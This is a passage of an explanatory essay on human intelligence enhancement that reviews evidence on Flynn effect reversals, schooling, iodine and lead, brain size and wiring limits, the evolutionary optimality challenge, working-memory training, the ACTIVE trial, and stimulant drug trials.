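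Even if the decline in Norwegian scores has an environmental cause, young Norwegians may not be reasoning less well. Scores can fall because words in a test drop out of use, or because people who rely on calculators become slower at arithmetic. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, reanalysed the Norwegian scores and traced the decline mainly to word comprehension and numerical reasoning, with no matching fall in the general factor. They found that the earlier gains did not consistently reflect a rise in general ability either. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* points out that a test can become outdated while ability also declines.

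*The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of more than 1.5 million Danish men, cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, report falling scores in reasoning with figures on a test that worked the same way in 2012 and 2022, so changes in the test cannot explain the decline. School closures during the pandemic may have contributed. Elsewhere the trends are mixed. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* examined about 200 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. Verbal fluency rose by 3.2 points a decade while verbal analogies fell by 3.0. The sample is small and highly selected, but opposite trends in two verbal skills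 are hard to explain by a change in one general ability.

### What a year of school adds

Children who stay at school longer have higher IQs, partly because able children choose to stay. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob published a meta-analysis of studies that tried to isolate the effect of schooling itself. It covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*. The studies used three designs, and *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports the average result for each:

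| Design | Gain per year of education (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 |
| Comparing people before and after a law extended compulsory schooling | 2.06 |
| Comparing people with the same earlier test score who then received different amounts of education | 1.20 |

The first design is convincing because a birthday a few days earlier or later should have almost no effect on ability, yet it can give a child an extra year of school. But children who start later usually catch up on schooling, so much of the 5-point difference may disappear.

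Changes in the law provide better evidence of lasting gains. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different districts made the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that used this staggered timing to analyze data on more than 100,000 men. Each additional year of school had added an average of 3.7 IQ points by age 19, so the two extra years would have added about 7.

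The estimate of 1.20 points is the least secure, because the earlier test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose two eighteen-year-olds score 110 and only one goes to university. Since abler people are more likely to go, that student's true ability was probably a little above 110. A later test may show the difference, and researchers would mistake it for an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* corrects for this and finds a smaller benefit from higher education.

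Schooling might also improve particular skills more than general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* tested this in about 1,100 Scots who took intelligence tests at ages 11 and 70. The best-fitting model linked education directly to certain subtests, with no effect through general intelligence (*g*). This weakens the case for counting each year of schooling as several points of general intelligence.

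Each study estimated the effect of one more year of school on people who already had a certain amount, and the gains appear smaller at later stages. We therefore can't multiply 5 IQ points a year by twelve years of school and conclude that education adds 60. Someone who already has a degree should expect little from another year at university.

### Iodine and lead

The thyroid gland uses iodine to make hormones that a fetus's brain needs to develop. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2005) combined studies of some 12,000 Chinese children and found that those in severely deficient areas scored about 12 points lower than those in areas with enough iodine. Children whose mothers had received iodine during pregnancy scored nearly 9 points higher than those whose mothers had not. Deficient villages also tend to be poor and remote, so some of the 12-point difference may have other causes. Even so, adding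 iodine to salt is probably one of the cheapest known ways to raise intelligence. It does little for an adult whose mother lacked iodine, because most of the damage occurs before birth.

Lead harms the developing brain even at low doses. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005) pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy. After adjustment for the mother's IQ and the quality of the home, children with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored 6.9 IQ points lower than those with 2.4. More than half of that loss, 3.9 points, occurred between 2.4 and 10 micrograms. American preschool children averaged about 15 micrograms in the late 1970s, when many cars still ran on leaded petrol, and now average less than 1. On these estimates, that reduction raised the average child's IQ by about 5 points. The reduction cannot explain most of the Flynn effect, though,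 because scores rose fastest before leaded petrol was widespread and more slowly after governments began to remove it.

### Removing harm and raising the ceiling

A child who already gets enough iodine gains nothing from taking more. The 12 points are the gap between a deprived child and an ordinary one. Reducing lead exposure has the same limitation, since exposure cannot fall below zero. These measures raise the average by helping people who would otherwise have fallen short of their potential, but they do not raise the upper limit of human ability.

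If the Flynn effect came mainly from removing harm, the lowest scores should have risen most, and some evidence suggests they did. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Danish gains between the 1950s and the 1980s were concentrated among lower-scoring men, perhaps because schools gave more attention to weaker pupils. Wikipedia's article *Flynn effect* describes a similar pattern among Spanish children, who gained 9.7 points in 30 years, mostly in the lower half of the range. The recent slowdown in rich countries also fits this explanation if most children there already had adequate food and schooling, though it could have other causes.

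A small gain in the average can still have a large effect on the number of very high scorers, provided that everyone shares in it. If scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 and everyone gains $d$ points, the proportion above a threshold $T$ becomes

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - 100 - d}{15}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a normal population below $z$ standard deviations. For a threshold of 145 and a gain of 5 points, the fraction in brackets falls from 3 to 2.67, and the proportion above the threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.38 per cent. The table shows how many times more people would exceed each threshold:

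| Gain for everyone | Above 130 | Above 145 | Above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 points | 2.1 times | 2.8 times | 3.9 times |
| 10 points | 4.0 times | 7.3 times | 14 times |

The multiples increase towards the right because the number of people falls quickly at higher scores. Almost twice as many people score between 140 and 145 as score above 145, and a 5-point gain lifts that whole group above 145.

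Removing a harm that affects only a minority produces far fewer additional high scorers than raising everyone's IQ by the same average amount. Suppose a tenth of a population lacks iodine and has an average IQ of 88, while everyone else averages 100. Curing the deficiency would raise the overall average by 1.2 points but increase the number of people above 145 by only about 10 per cent. If everyone gained 1.2 points instead, that number would rise by about 30 per cent.

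## What limits the intelligence of a human brain?

Better food and schooling can bring people closer to their potential, but they don't explain what limits that potential. A brain has to run on the energy the body can spare, fit through the birth canal, and send signals along slow, bulky nerve fibres. These constraints would probably stop evolution from producing ever larger and cleverer brains. They don't explain why the average person has an IQ of 100 rather than 130, because some people with the same kind of brain already score far higher than average.

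### Energy, heat and birth

The brain uses a fifth of the body's resting energy but makes up only about 2 per cent of its weight. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts the brain's power use at 15 watts, while other writers often say 20. Most of this energy goes to communication. Communication accounts for 80 per cent of energy use in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, according to the science writer Douglas Fox (2011) in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. A newborn's brain uses 65 per cent of the body's resting energy.

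All of that energy ends up as heat inside a well-insulated skull. Blood carries the heat away, so a larger brain would need either cooler blood or more of it. Hofman thinks the heart and blood vessels could evolve to cope. He cites modelling by Peter Cochrane and colleagues suggesting that heat and energy alone would not limit the brain until it reached at least ten times its present size.

Walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, which restricts the size of a newborn's head. Hofman doubts that this limits the adult brain, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size and a species could evolve larger adult brains by growing them for longer after birth. Caesarean sections have also loosened the constraint at birth, since the baby does not have to pass through the pelvis.

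### Wiring and noise

A larger brain can hold more neurons, but they have to communicate to be of any use. If each of $U$ units had its own fibre to every other unit, the number of connections would be

$$C = U(U-1)$$

If every neuron connected to every other, doubling the neurons from 1,000 to 2,000 would increase the connections from about one million to about four million. A large brain has no room for so many connections, so its neurons form clusters with many local links and relatively few long ones. Hofman estimates that each cluster in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, and that a signal needs about two steps to get from one cluster to another.

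Wiring takes up a growing share of the space as brains get larger. White matter, which consists of long nerve fibres called axons, makes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human brain. Hofman's model predicts that white matter would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, a little over twice the human size.

Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. The fastest axons carry a signal across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, and many are slower. Thicker axons are faster, but Fox reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use while raising its speed by only about 40 per cent. If that relationship holds, an axon must be four times as wide to be twice as fast, and it then uses four times the energy and takes up sixteen times the volume.

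Smaller neurons would shorten the distances but be less reliable. A neuron produces its electrical pulses with ion channels, tiny protein valves that random thermal motion can flip open. A large neuron has so many channels that a few accidental openings make no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single such opening could set off a false pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain are already close to this size and probably produce about six false pulses a second.

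*Principles of Neural Design* (Sterling and Laughlin, 2015) explains much of the brain's layout as a way of saving space and energy. Sending information faster down a single axon takes disproportionately more of both, so brains mostly use large numbers of thin, slow axons and keep them as short as possible.

Hofman argues that a brain of our general design would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present volume. Cochrane's group put the optimum at about twice the present volume and found that today's brain processes 20 to 30 per cent less than it would at that size, so a brain of optimal size would process only 25 to 43 per cent more than ours. Neither model measures intelligence. Hofman's peak is the size at which the regions beneath the cortex would stop growing, and he infers that larger brains would be worse at integrating information.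 Laughlin told Fox that he doubts there is any hard limit and expects each addition to bring a smaller benefit than the last, which seems a safer conclusion than any particular volume.

### Brain size and IQ

Brain size alone explains little of the difference in intelligence between species. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, yet Fox writes that cows are no smarter. Primates have an advantage because their neurons stay small as their brains grow. A rodent would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms to hold 100 billion neurons, the human total that Hofman and Fox use. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* gives a lower human total of 86 billion.

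People with larger brains score slightly higher on cognitive tests, on average. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) cites a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives about 0.4. Large imaging studies have found weaker relationships. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox et al., 2019) found a correlation of 0.28 in about 29,000 British adults. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019) found 0.19 in 13,608 people from the same project, using a single short reasoning test.

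Some of this correlation could come from family background, since a comfortable childhood might produce both a larger brain and a higher score. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee et al., 2019) therefore compared siblings. The sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.18.

Suppose that the whole correlation $r$ is causal and that the relationship stays the same at any size. Someone whose brain is $z$ standard deviations larger would then gain $15rz$ IQ points. If one standard deviation of brain volume is about 120 cubic centimetres, a little under a tenth of the average brain, the predictions are as follows:

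| Correlation | Gain from a brain one standard deviation larger | Extra volume needed for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (siblings) | 2.7 points | 1,330 cm³ |
| 0.28 (large British sample) | 4.2 points | 860 cm³ |
| 0.40 (Bostrom and colleagues) | 6.0 points | 600 cm³ |

Substantial enhancement through size alone would require a brain nearly half again as large as the average, even on the most generous figure, and about twice the average on the sibling figure. Nobody has a healthy brain twice the average size, so the calculation mainly shows that enlarging the brain is a weak way to raise intelligence. Brain size also varies widely among accomplished writers. The Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed about 2,000 grams. The brain of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed about 1,000, though he died at 80 and old age shrinks the brain.

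The arrangement of connections might matter more than brain volume. Fox describes a 2009 study by Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues in which people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs. This fitted the idea that communication between brain areas limits intelligence, but the result has not held up well. Kruschwitz and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar relationship in scans of 1,096 people and found no association between functional global network efficiency and general, crystallized or fluid intelligence. Neuroscientists still cannot tell from a healthy brain what makes a person intelligent.

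### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, describe a limit on the brain's output and estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. Ten bits can pick out one possibility from about 1,000. Meister gave The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, the example of a typist, who could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

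The typing estimate starts with an expert who types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten characters. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because the text before it usually makes the next letter easy to guess. The total is

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

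Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which suggests that they do rely on the predictability of English.

People also take in information slowly, so slow fingers cannot be the whole explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of nearly 18 bits a second. The senses gather about a billion bits a second, 100 million times as much as people use. Zheng and Meister have no explanation for this ratio. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the cause, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second.

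The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The result also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second when counting sounds and about 13 when counting words.

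Critics also object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing the body's posture alone would take about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 independent groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. Zheng and Meister would exclude most of those differences because they count only variations that matter to the task.

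Even if the estimate is right, it does not limit how intelligent a person can be. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the quantity as the rate at which people form task-relevant distinctions and turn them into outcomes. A chess player who chooses one of 32 legal moves produces 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for five minutes therefore produces a sixtieth of a bit per second, while a beginner who moves after two seconds produces 2.5 bits per second, which is 150 times faster, but plays far worse. The limit does constrain how quickly a clever person can read, write or explain something, which is a serious handicap in some kinds of work.

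### Why evolution has not already done it

Intelligence seems so useful that we might ask why evolution did not give us more. Bostrom and Sandberg test any proposed enhancement with a similar question, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? The intelligence researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen uses the name Algernon's law for a related principle, that any change evolution could have made to the brain but did not is neutral or harmful to reproduction. The name comes from a Daniel Keyes story about a mouse whose surgically raised intelligence later collapses.

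Bostrom and Sandberg's answers fall into three categories. In some cases the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Suppose a change made the brain somewhat more capable but increased its power use by 10 per cent. On the 20-watt figure, it would use an extra 2 watts, or about 40 kilocalories a day. Over a year that is roughly a week's food, and needing that much more could have been fatal in a famine. Someone in a rich country could get the extra energy by eating half a banana a day.

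The same reasoning does not justify every intervention. Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, let people sleep less. This would now do little harm if sleep only saved energy, but sleep has other functions that scientists do not fully understand, so cutting back on it may still be harmful.

People may also value something that evolution does not favour. Natural selection promotes whatever leaves more surviving descendants, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. If a change made someone so absorbed in mathematics that they had one child instead of three, selection would remove it, yet the person might think it an excellent trade. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who defends an enhancement this way should be able to say how it would reduce reproduction and why it is still worthwhile. If they cannot, the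 enhancement may cause a medical problem that nobody has noticed yet.

Their last answer is that evolution is restricted in what it can do. It cannot make silicon chips, and it can get stuck with a design that every small change would make worse. It is also slow. If each copy of a gene variant gives an advantage $s$, the number of generations it takes to spread from a frequency of $p_0$ to $p_t$ is approximately

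$$t = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{p_t\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p_t)}$$

A variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent. That is 230,000 years, most of the time our species has existed. This figure applies to a variant that helps even in a single copy, although Bostrom and Sandberg give it for a recessive mutation. A recessive variant would need about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would inherit two copies.

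The ability to digest milk as an adult is a useful trait that has not yet spread to everyone. Bostrom and colleagues report that selection has favoured it for 5,000 to 10,000 years, yet only about 35 per cent of adults have it. Other people can take a lactase pill with milk, and the challenge gives no reason to suspect a hidden drawback.

Such an example is harder to find for intelligence. Bostrom and colleagues point to signs of recent selection on two genes involved in brain development. *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin is not explained by increased intelligence* (Mekel-Bobrov et al., 2007) reports tests of about 2,400 people, in which those with the favoured variants did not have higher IQs.

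The challenge is most persuasive against simple changes. If a slightly higher level of one brain chemical made people much more intelligent without any drawback, evolution could probably have raised it long ago. The challenge is less persuasive against a change that requires many genes to vary together, or one whose drawbacks no longer matter. It can't replace a trial in either case, since a proposal with a good answer to the challenge may still fail.

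### What exceptional people show

Perhaps 250,000 people are 4 standard deviations or more above the mean in intelligence. Their brains run on ordinary food at normal temperatures, and they were born in the usual ways. High scores at this level seem to reflect real ability. In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Kell, Lubinski and Benbow followed 320 Americans who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By 38, about 44 per cent had doctorates, compared with about 2 per cent of the American population.

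This is strong evidence that substantial enhancement is physically possible. A human body can evidently support an IQ of 160, which is twice as far above average as the threshold. The evidence also weakens the suspicion that much higher intelligence must come with severe drawbacks. There could still be subtler ones, and a study that recruits children with very high test scores will miss anyone whose unusual brain development went badly.

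But exceptional people developed that way from the start. Their existence doesn't show that a forty-year-old can gain 60 IQ points, just as the existence of tall people doesn't show that a forty-year-old can grow taller. It supports the hope of creating new people with greater ability much more directly than the hope of enhancing existing adults.

Benson-Tilsen wants to go further and create many people 7 standard deviations above the mean, because he believes that making AI safely will require solving problems too hard for anyone now alive. Demographers estimate that roughly 117 billion people have ever been born. On a normal curve, the expected number of them at that level is only about 0.15, so there has most likely never been such a person.

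What works at 4 standard deviations above average may not work at 7, as height shows. Among men with an average height of 176 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, someone 4 standard deviations above average is 204 centimetres tall, which is unremarkable in professional basketball. Yao Ming, at 229 centimetres, is more than 7 standard deviations above that average. He became one of the best players in the world, but repeated foot and ankle injuries ended his career at 30. Brains may not behave like skeletons, and an IQ of 205, which is 7 standard deviations above average, may be perfectly healthy. But nobody has met a person with an IQ that high, so the evidence has to come from how the genes that influence intelligence combine.

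## Can training, drugs or brain stimulation make an adult more intelligent?

People with exceptionally high IQs developed that way from childhood, but an adult who wants to become more intelligent starts with a brain that has already grown. Methods for adults include computer exercises, stimulant drugs and weak electric currents applied to the scalp. Each has improved performance on some task in at least one trial, but the average gains are small, equivalent to a few IQ points even on a generous conversion, and there is little sign that they extend to general ability.

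### Training working memory

Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. People with more of it tend to do better on reasoning tests. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes the resulting hope that, if differences in working memory cause differences in intelligence, training working memory should raise intelligence too.

The best-known exercise is the dual n-back task. Every three seconds a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. The player presses one key if the square is where it was *n* steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as it was then. Suppose *n* is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, R, T. The second K is a match, but the second T is not, because it comes three steps after the first. The program raises *n* when the player does well and lowers it when they struggle, so the task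 stays difficult.

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, had people practise this task for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Most of them took a pattern-completion test of fluid intelligence before and after the training. Those who trained improved more than people who had done nothing between the tests, and the paper reports that the gain grew with the amount of training. This would be far transfer, an improvement on tasks unlike those practised.

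Training explained 7 per cent of the variance in the reasoning results. If this means variance in how much people improved, as is usual in such a design, the difference between two equal groups is

$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.07}{1-0.07}} \approx 0.55$$

standard deviations of improvement. People differ less in how much they improve than in their scores. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two sittings, the gain would be about 0.43 standard deviations of the score itself, or 6 IQ points. That would be a remarkable return on a few hours' practice.

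The evidence had problems, however. David Moody pointed out in 2009 that the group with the least training had taken a different reasoning test from the others, which makes the apparent effect of extra training hard to interpret. The other groups had only 10 minutes for a test that normally allows 45, so they never reached most of the harder items. The comparison groups also did nothing between their two tests. They therefore controlled for familiarity with the test, but not for the possibility that people who had spent weeks on a demanding brain exercise may have expected to do better or tried harder the second time.

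An active control group, which spends as long on some other plausible exercise, removes most of this difference. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared young adults who did 20 sessions of dual n-back with a matched group who did 20 sessions of tracking moving objects. Both groups became much better at the task they practised and were still better at it six months later. Neither improved more than untrained people on fluid intelligence, standard IQ tests, reading or even other tests of working memory. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) made a similar comparison over five weeks in 57 people aged 30 to 60, with processing-speed exercises as the control, and also found no gain in fluid intelligence.

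Single trials of this size could easily miss an effect of 2 or 3 points. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, therefore combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* gives their results for non-verbal ability in adults, which convert to IQ points as follows:

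| Training | Comparison group | Gain (standard deviations) | Gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working memory training | Untreated | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| All working memory training | Given another activity | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| N-back only | Untreated | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| N-back only | Given another activity | 0.15 | 2.3 |

Comparing trained people with an active control group reduces the measured gain by between two fifths and half. The rest is also doubtful, because the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and only one test of non-verbal ability. In four of the five, the control group's score fell, for no known reason, by more than the trained group's rose. If a trained group goes from 100 to 102 while its control group drops from 100 to 95, the study will report a benefit of 7 points, although 5 of them come from the control group's decline.

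Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and their colleagues pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses. They found that working memory training improves performance on similar memory tasks, but that far transfer disappears after accounting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* presents their analysis as the current state of the evidence in psychology.

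*Training Working Memory for Two Years* found no measurable change in the ability underlying tests of acquired knowledge. This weakens the objection that a few weeks of training is too short, at least for the teenage students who took part. The trained group's results on individual tests ranged from 0.33 standard deviations worse than expected to 0.21 better, so a researcher who used only one test could have reported anything from a loss of 5 IQ points to a gain of 3. The students did get better at the working memory tasks, perhaps because they learned methods, such as grouping the items, that don't help with a pattern puzzle.

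### Twenty years of the ACTIVE trial

Researchers have followed older people for much longer after training. ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over in 1998 and 1999. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to no training. Training consisted of up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. In the speed exercises, people found and identified objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter times. Some of those who completed at least eight sessions received booster sessions about one and three years later.

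Immediately after training, 87 per cent of the speed group, 74 per cent of the reasoning group and 26 per cent of the memory group had reliably improved at the skill they had practised. *Alzheimer’s disease prevention* reports that the speed and reasoning groups were still better at those skills ten years later. The gains lasted impressively long for so little training, but they aren't far transfer. The reasoning course taught people to find the rule in a series, and they got better at problems of that kind. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING*, acknowledge that such training usually fails to improve untrained abilities or everyday functioning. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) links all three kinds of training to better everyday functioning after ten years, but the participants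 reported on their own functioning and knew whether they had been trained.

The latest follow-up, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026), used records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to track dementia diagnoses in 2,021 of the participants. Within 20 years, 48.7 per cent of the untrained group had been diagnosed with dementia. People who had both speed training and boosters had a hazard ratio of about 0.75, which means that at any given time their chance of a first diagnosis was about three quarters of the untrained group's. Speed training without boosters had no significant effect (a ratio of 1.01), and neither did memory or reasoning training.

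NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) presents this result as a 25 per cent lower rate of diagnosis. The evidence is less secure than that figure suggests, because only people who had finished most of the course could receive boosters, and people who finish courses may be healthier than those who drop out. The fairer comparison, with people who were equally eligible but did not get boosters, gave a ratio of 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.0. A ratio of 1.0 means no effect, so the boosters may have made no difference. The public registration of the analysis also left out the boosters, which Coe and colleagues describe as an oversight.

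Delaying dementia would be very valuable, arguably more so than adding a few IQ points at age 30. But the delay can't be converted into IQ points. A diagnosis means that someone's abilities have fallen a long way, but it doesn't show whether training had raised them beforehand.

Other studies of speed training have measured outcomes closer to daily life. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* cites a 48 per cent reduction in at-fault car crashes. Much of the exercise is practice at spotting things quickly at the edge of vision, so it could plausibly reduce crashes without changing general ability. In the paper's own 2025 trial, healthy older adults did similar exercises, and researchers looked for changes in a protein that brain cells use to package the chemical messenger acetylcholine. A change in brain chemistry might explain how training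 helps but, like a dementia diagnosis, it is not a measure of intelligence.

### How stimulants act

The drugs usually proposed for making adults more intelligent are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate and, in some countries, dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day.

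Neurons signal to each other by releasing chemicals, which transporter proteins pump back into the cell. Methylphenidate blocks the pump for dopamine and, more weakly, the one for norepinephrine, so both chemicals stay active for longer. Dextroamphetamine does this too, and makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine pump only weakly, and seems to affect several other signalling systems, including one that keeps people awake. Dopamine influences motivation, attention and working memory. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* explains that too little dopamine can make it hard to concentrate, while too much can make people impulsive and impair control over their own thinking. A drug that brings one person closer to the best level may therefore push another past it.

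Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that had compared a single dose of one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. The last column below shows what the average effects would be worth if they applied equally to everything an IQ test measures:

| Drug | Studies | Average effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Equivalent in IQ points |
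|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | 1.8 (0.3 to 3.2) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | 3.2 (1.4 to 4.8) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | 3.2 (−0.9 to 7.1) |

They don't apply equally. Methylphenidate had its clearest effects on recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and the ability to suppress an automatic response (0.27), but showed no reliable effect on switching between tasks or on spatial working memory. Modafinil had a clear effect only on keeping the contents of working memory up to date (0.28). Multiplying 0.43 by 15 gives 6 points, but these are points on a recall test. If someone gains $d$ standard deviations on just one of $k$ equally weighted subtests, and the average correlation between subtests is $r$, their IQ rises by

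$$\Delta \text{IQ} = \frac{15\,d}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,r}}$$

With ten subtests and an average correlation of 0.5, the methylphenidate gain in recall would add less than 1 point to the overall IQ.

Roberts and colleagues made choices that favoured the drugs. If a study had tried several doses, they used the results for the highest, and if it had tested people repeatedly, they used the results from when the drug should have been most concentrated in the blood. They also had to leave out 22 published papers, many of which had found no effect, because they lacked usable data, so the true averages may be lower.

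Roberts and colleagues are too negative about dextroamphetamine, concluding that it "produces no improvements in cognition" and can probably be dropped from future research. Its average effect was the same as methylphenidate's, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their test for a negligible effect was also inconclusive. An earlier meta-analysis by Ilieva, Hook and Farah, *Prescription Stimulants’ Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants. According to Roberts and colleagues' summary, the drugs improved memory after a delay by 0.45 standard deviations and self-control and short-term memory by 0.20, with no significant effect on working memory.

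*Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no drug effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's thinking). The participants nevertheless thought they had done better on the drug. Many users are likewise convinced that stimulants make them cleverer, perhaps because it is easy to mistake feeling alert and interested in a task for doing it well.

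### More effort, worse solutions

Most laboratory tests are short and simple, so they may miss what a drug does to someone working on a hard problem. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used the knapsack problem. A player sees a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and has to choose the most valuable combination that stays within a weight limit. In symbols, the task is to

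$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i x_i \le W$$

where $v_i$ and $w_i$ are the value and weight of item $i$, $W$ is the limit, and $x_i$ is 1 for an item that goes in and 0 for one that stays out. With 12 items there are 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, too many to check by hand in a few minutes.

The "greedy" method, which takes the items with the most value for their weight first, can miss the best answer. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others weigh 5 each and are worth 7 each. A player using the greedy method takes the 6-kilogram item first, has no room for another, and ends with a value of 9. Taking the other two instead gives 14. Bowman and colleagues graded each problem from 0 to 4 by how many items a player must choose correctly before the greedy method will complete the best selection.

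Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 took one capsule on each of four days, at least a week apart. Each capsule contained 30 milligrams of methylphenidate, 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo. These doses are high by medical standards and were chosen to match what people take without a prescription. The order varied between volunteers, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. Ninety minutes after each capsule, the volunteers attempted eight problems of 10 or 12 items, twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

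The volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The value of their knapsacks fell by a statistically significant amount on the drugs, but the fall looks very small, with a coefficient of −0.003 on a scale where the best possible knapsack counts as 1. The drugs had a much larger effect on effort. On methylphenidate, people spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out 6 more times. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems with methylphenidate as on the hardest ones with the placebo. On dextroamphetamine, they took 19 seconds longer and made 7 more moves. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and could have been due to chance.

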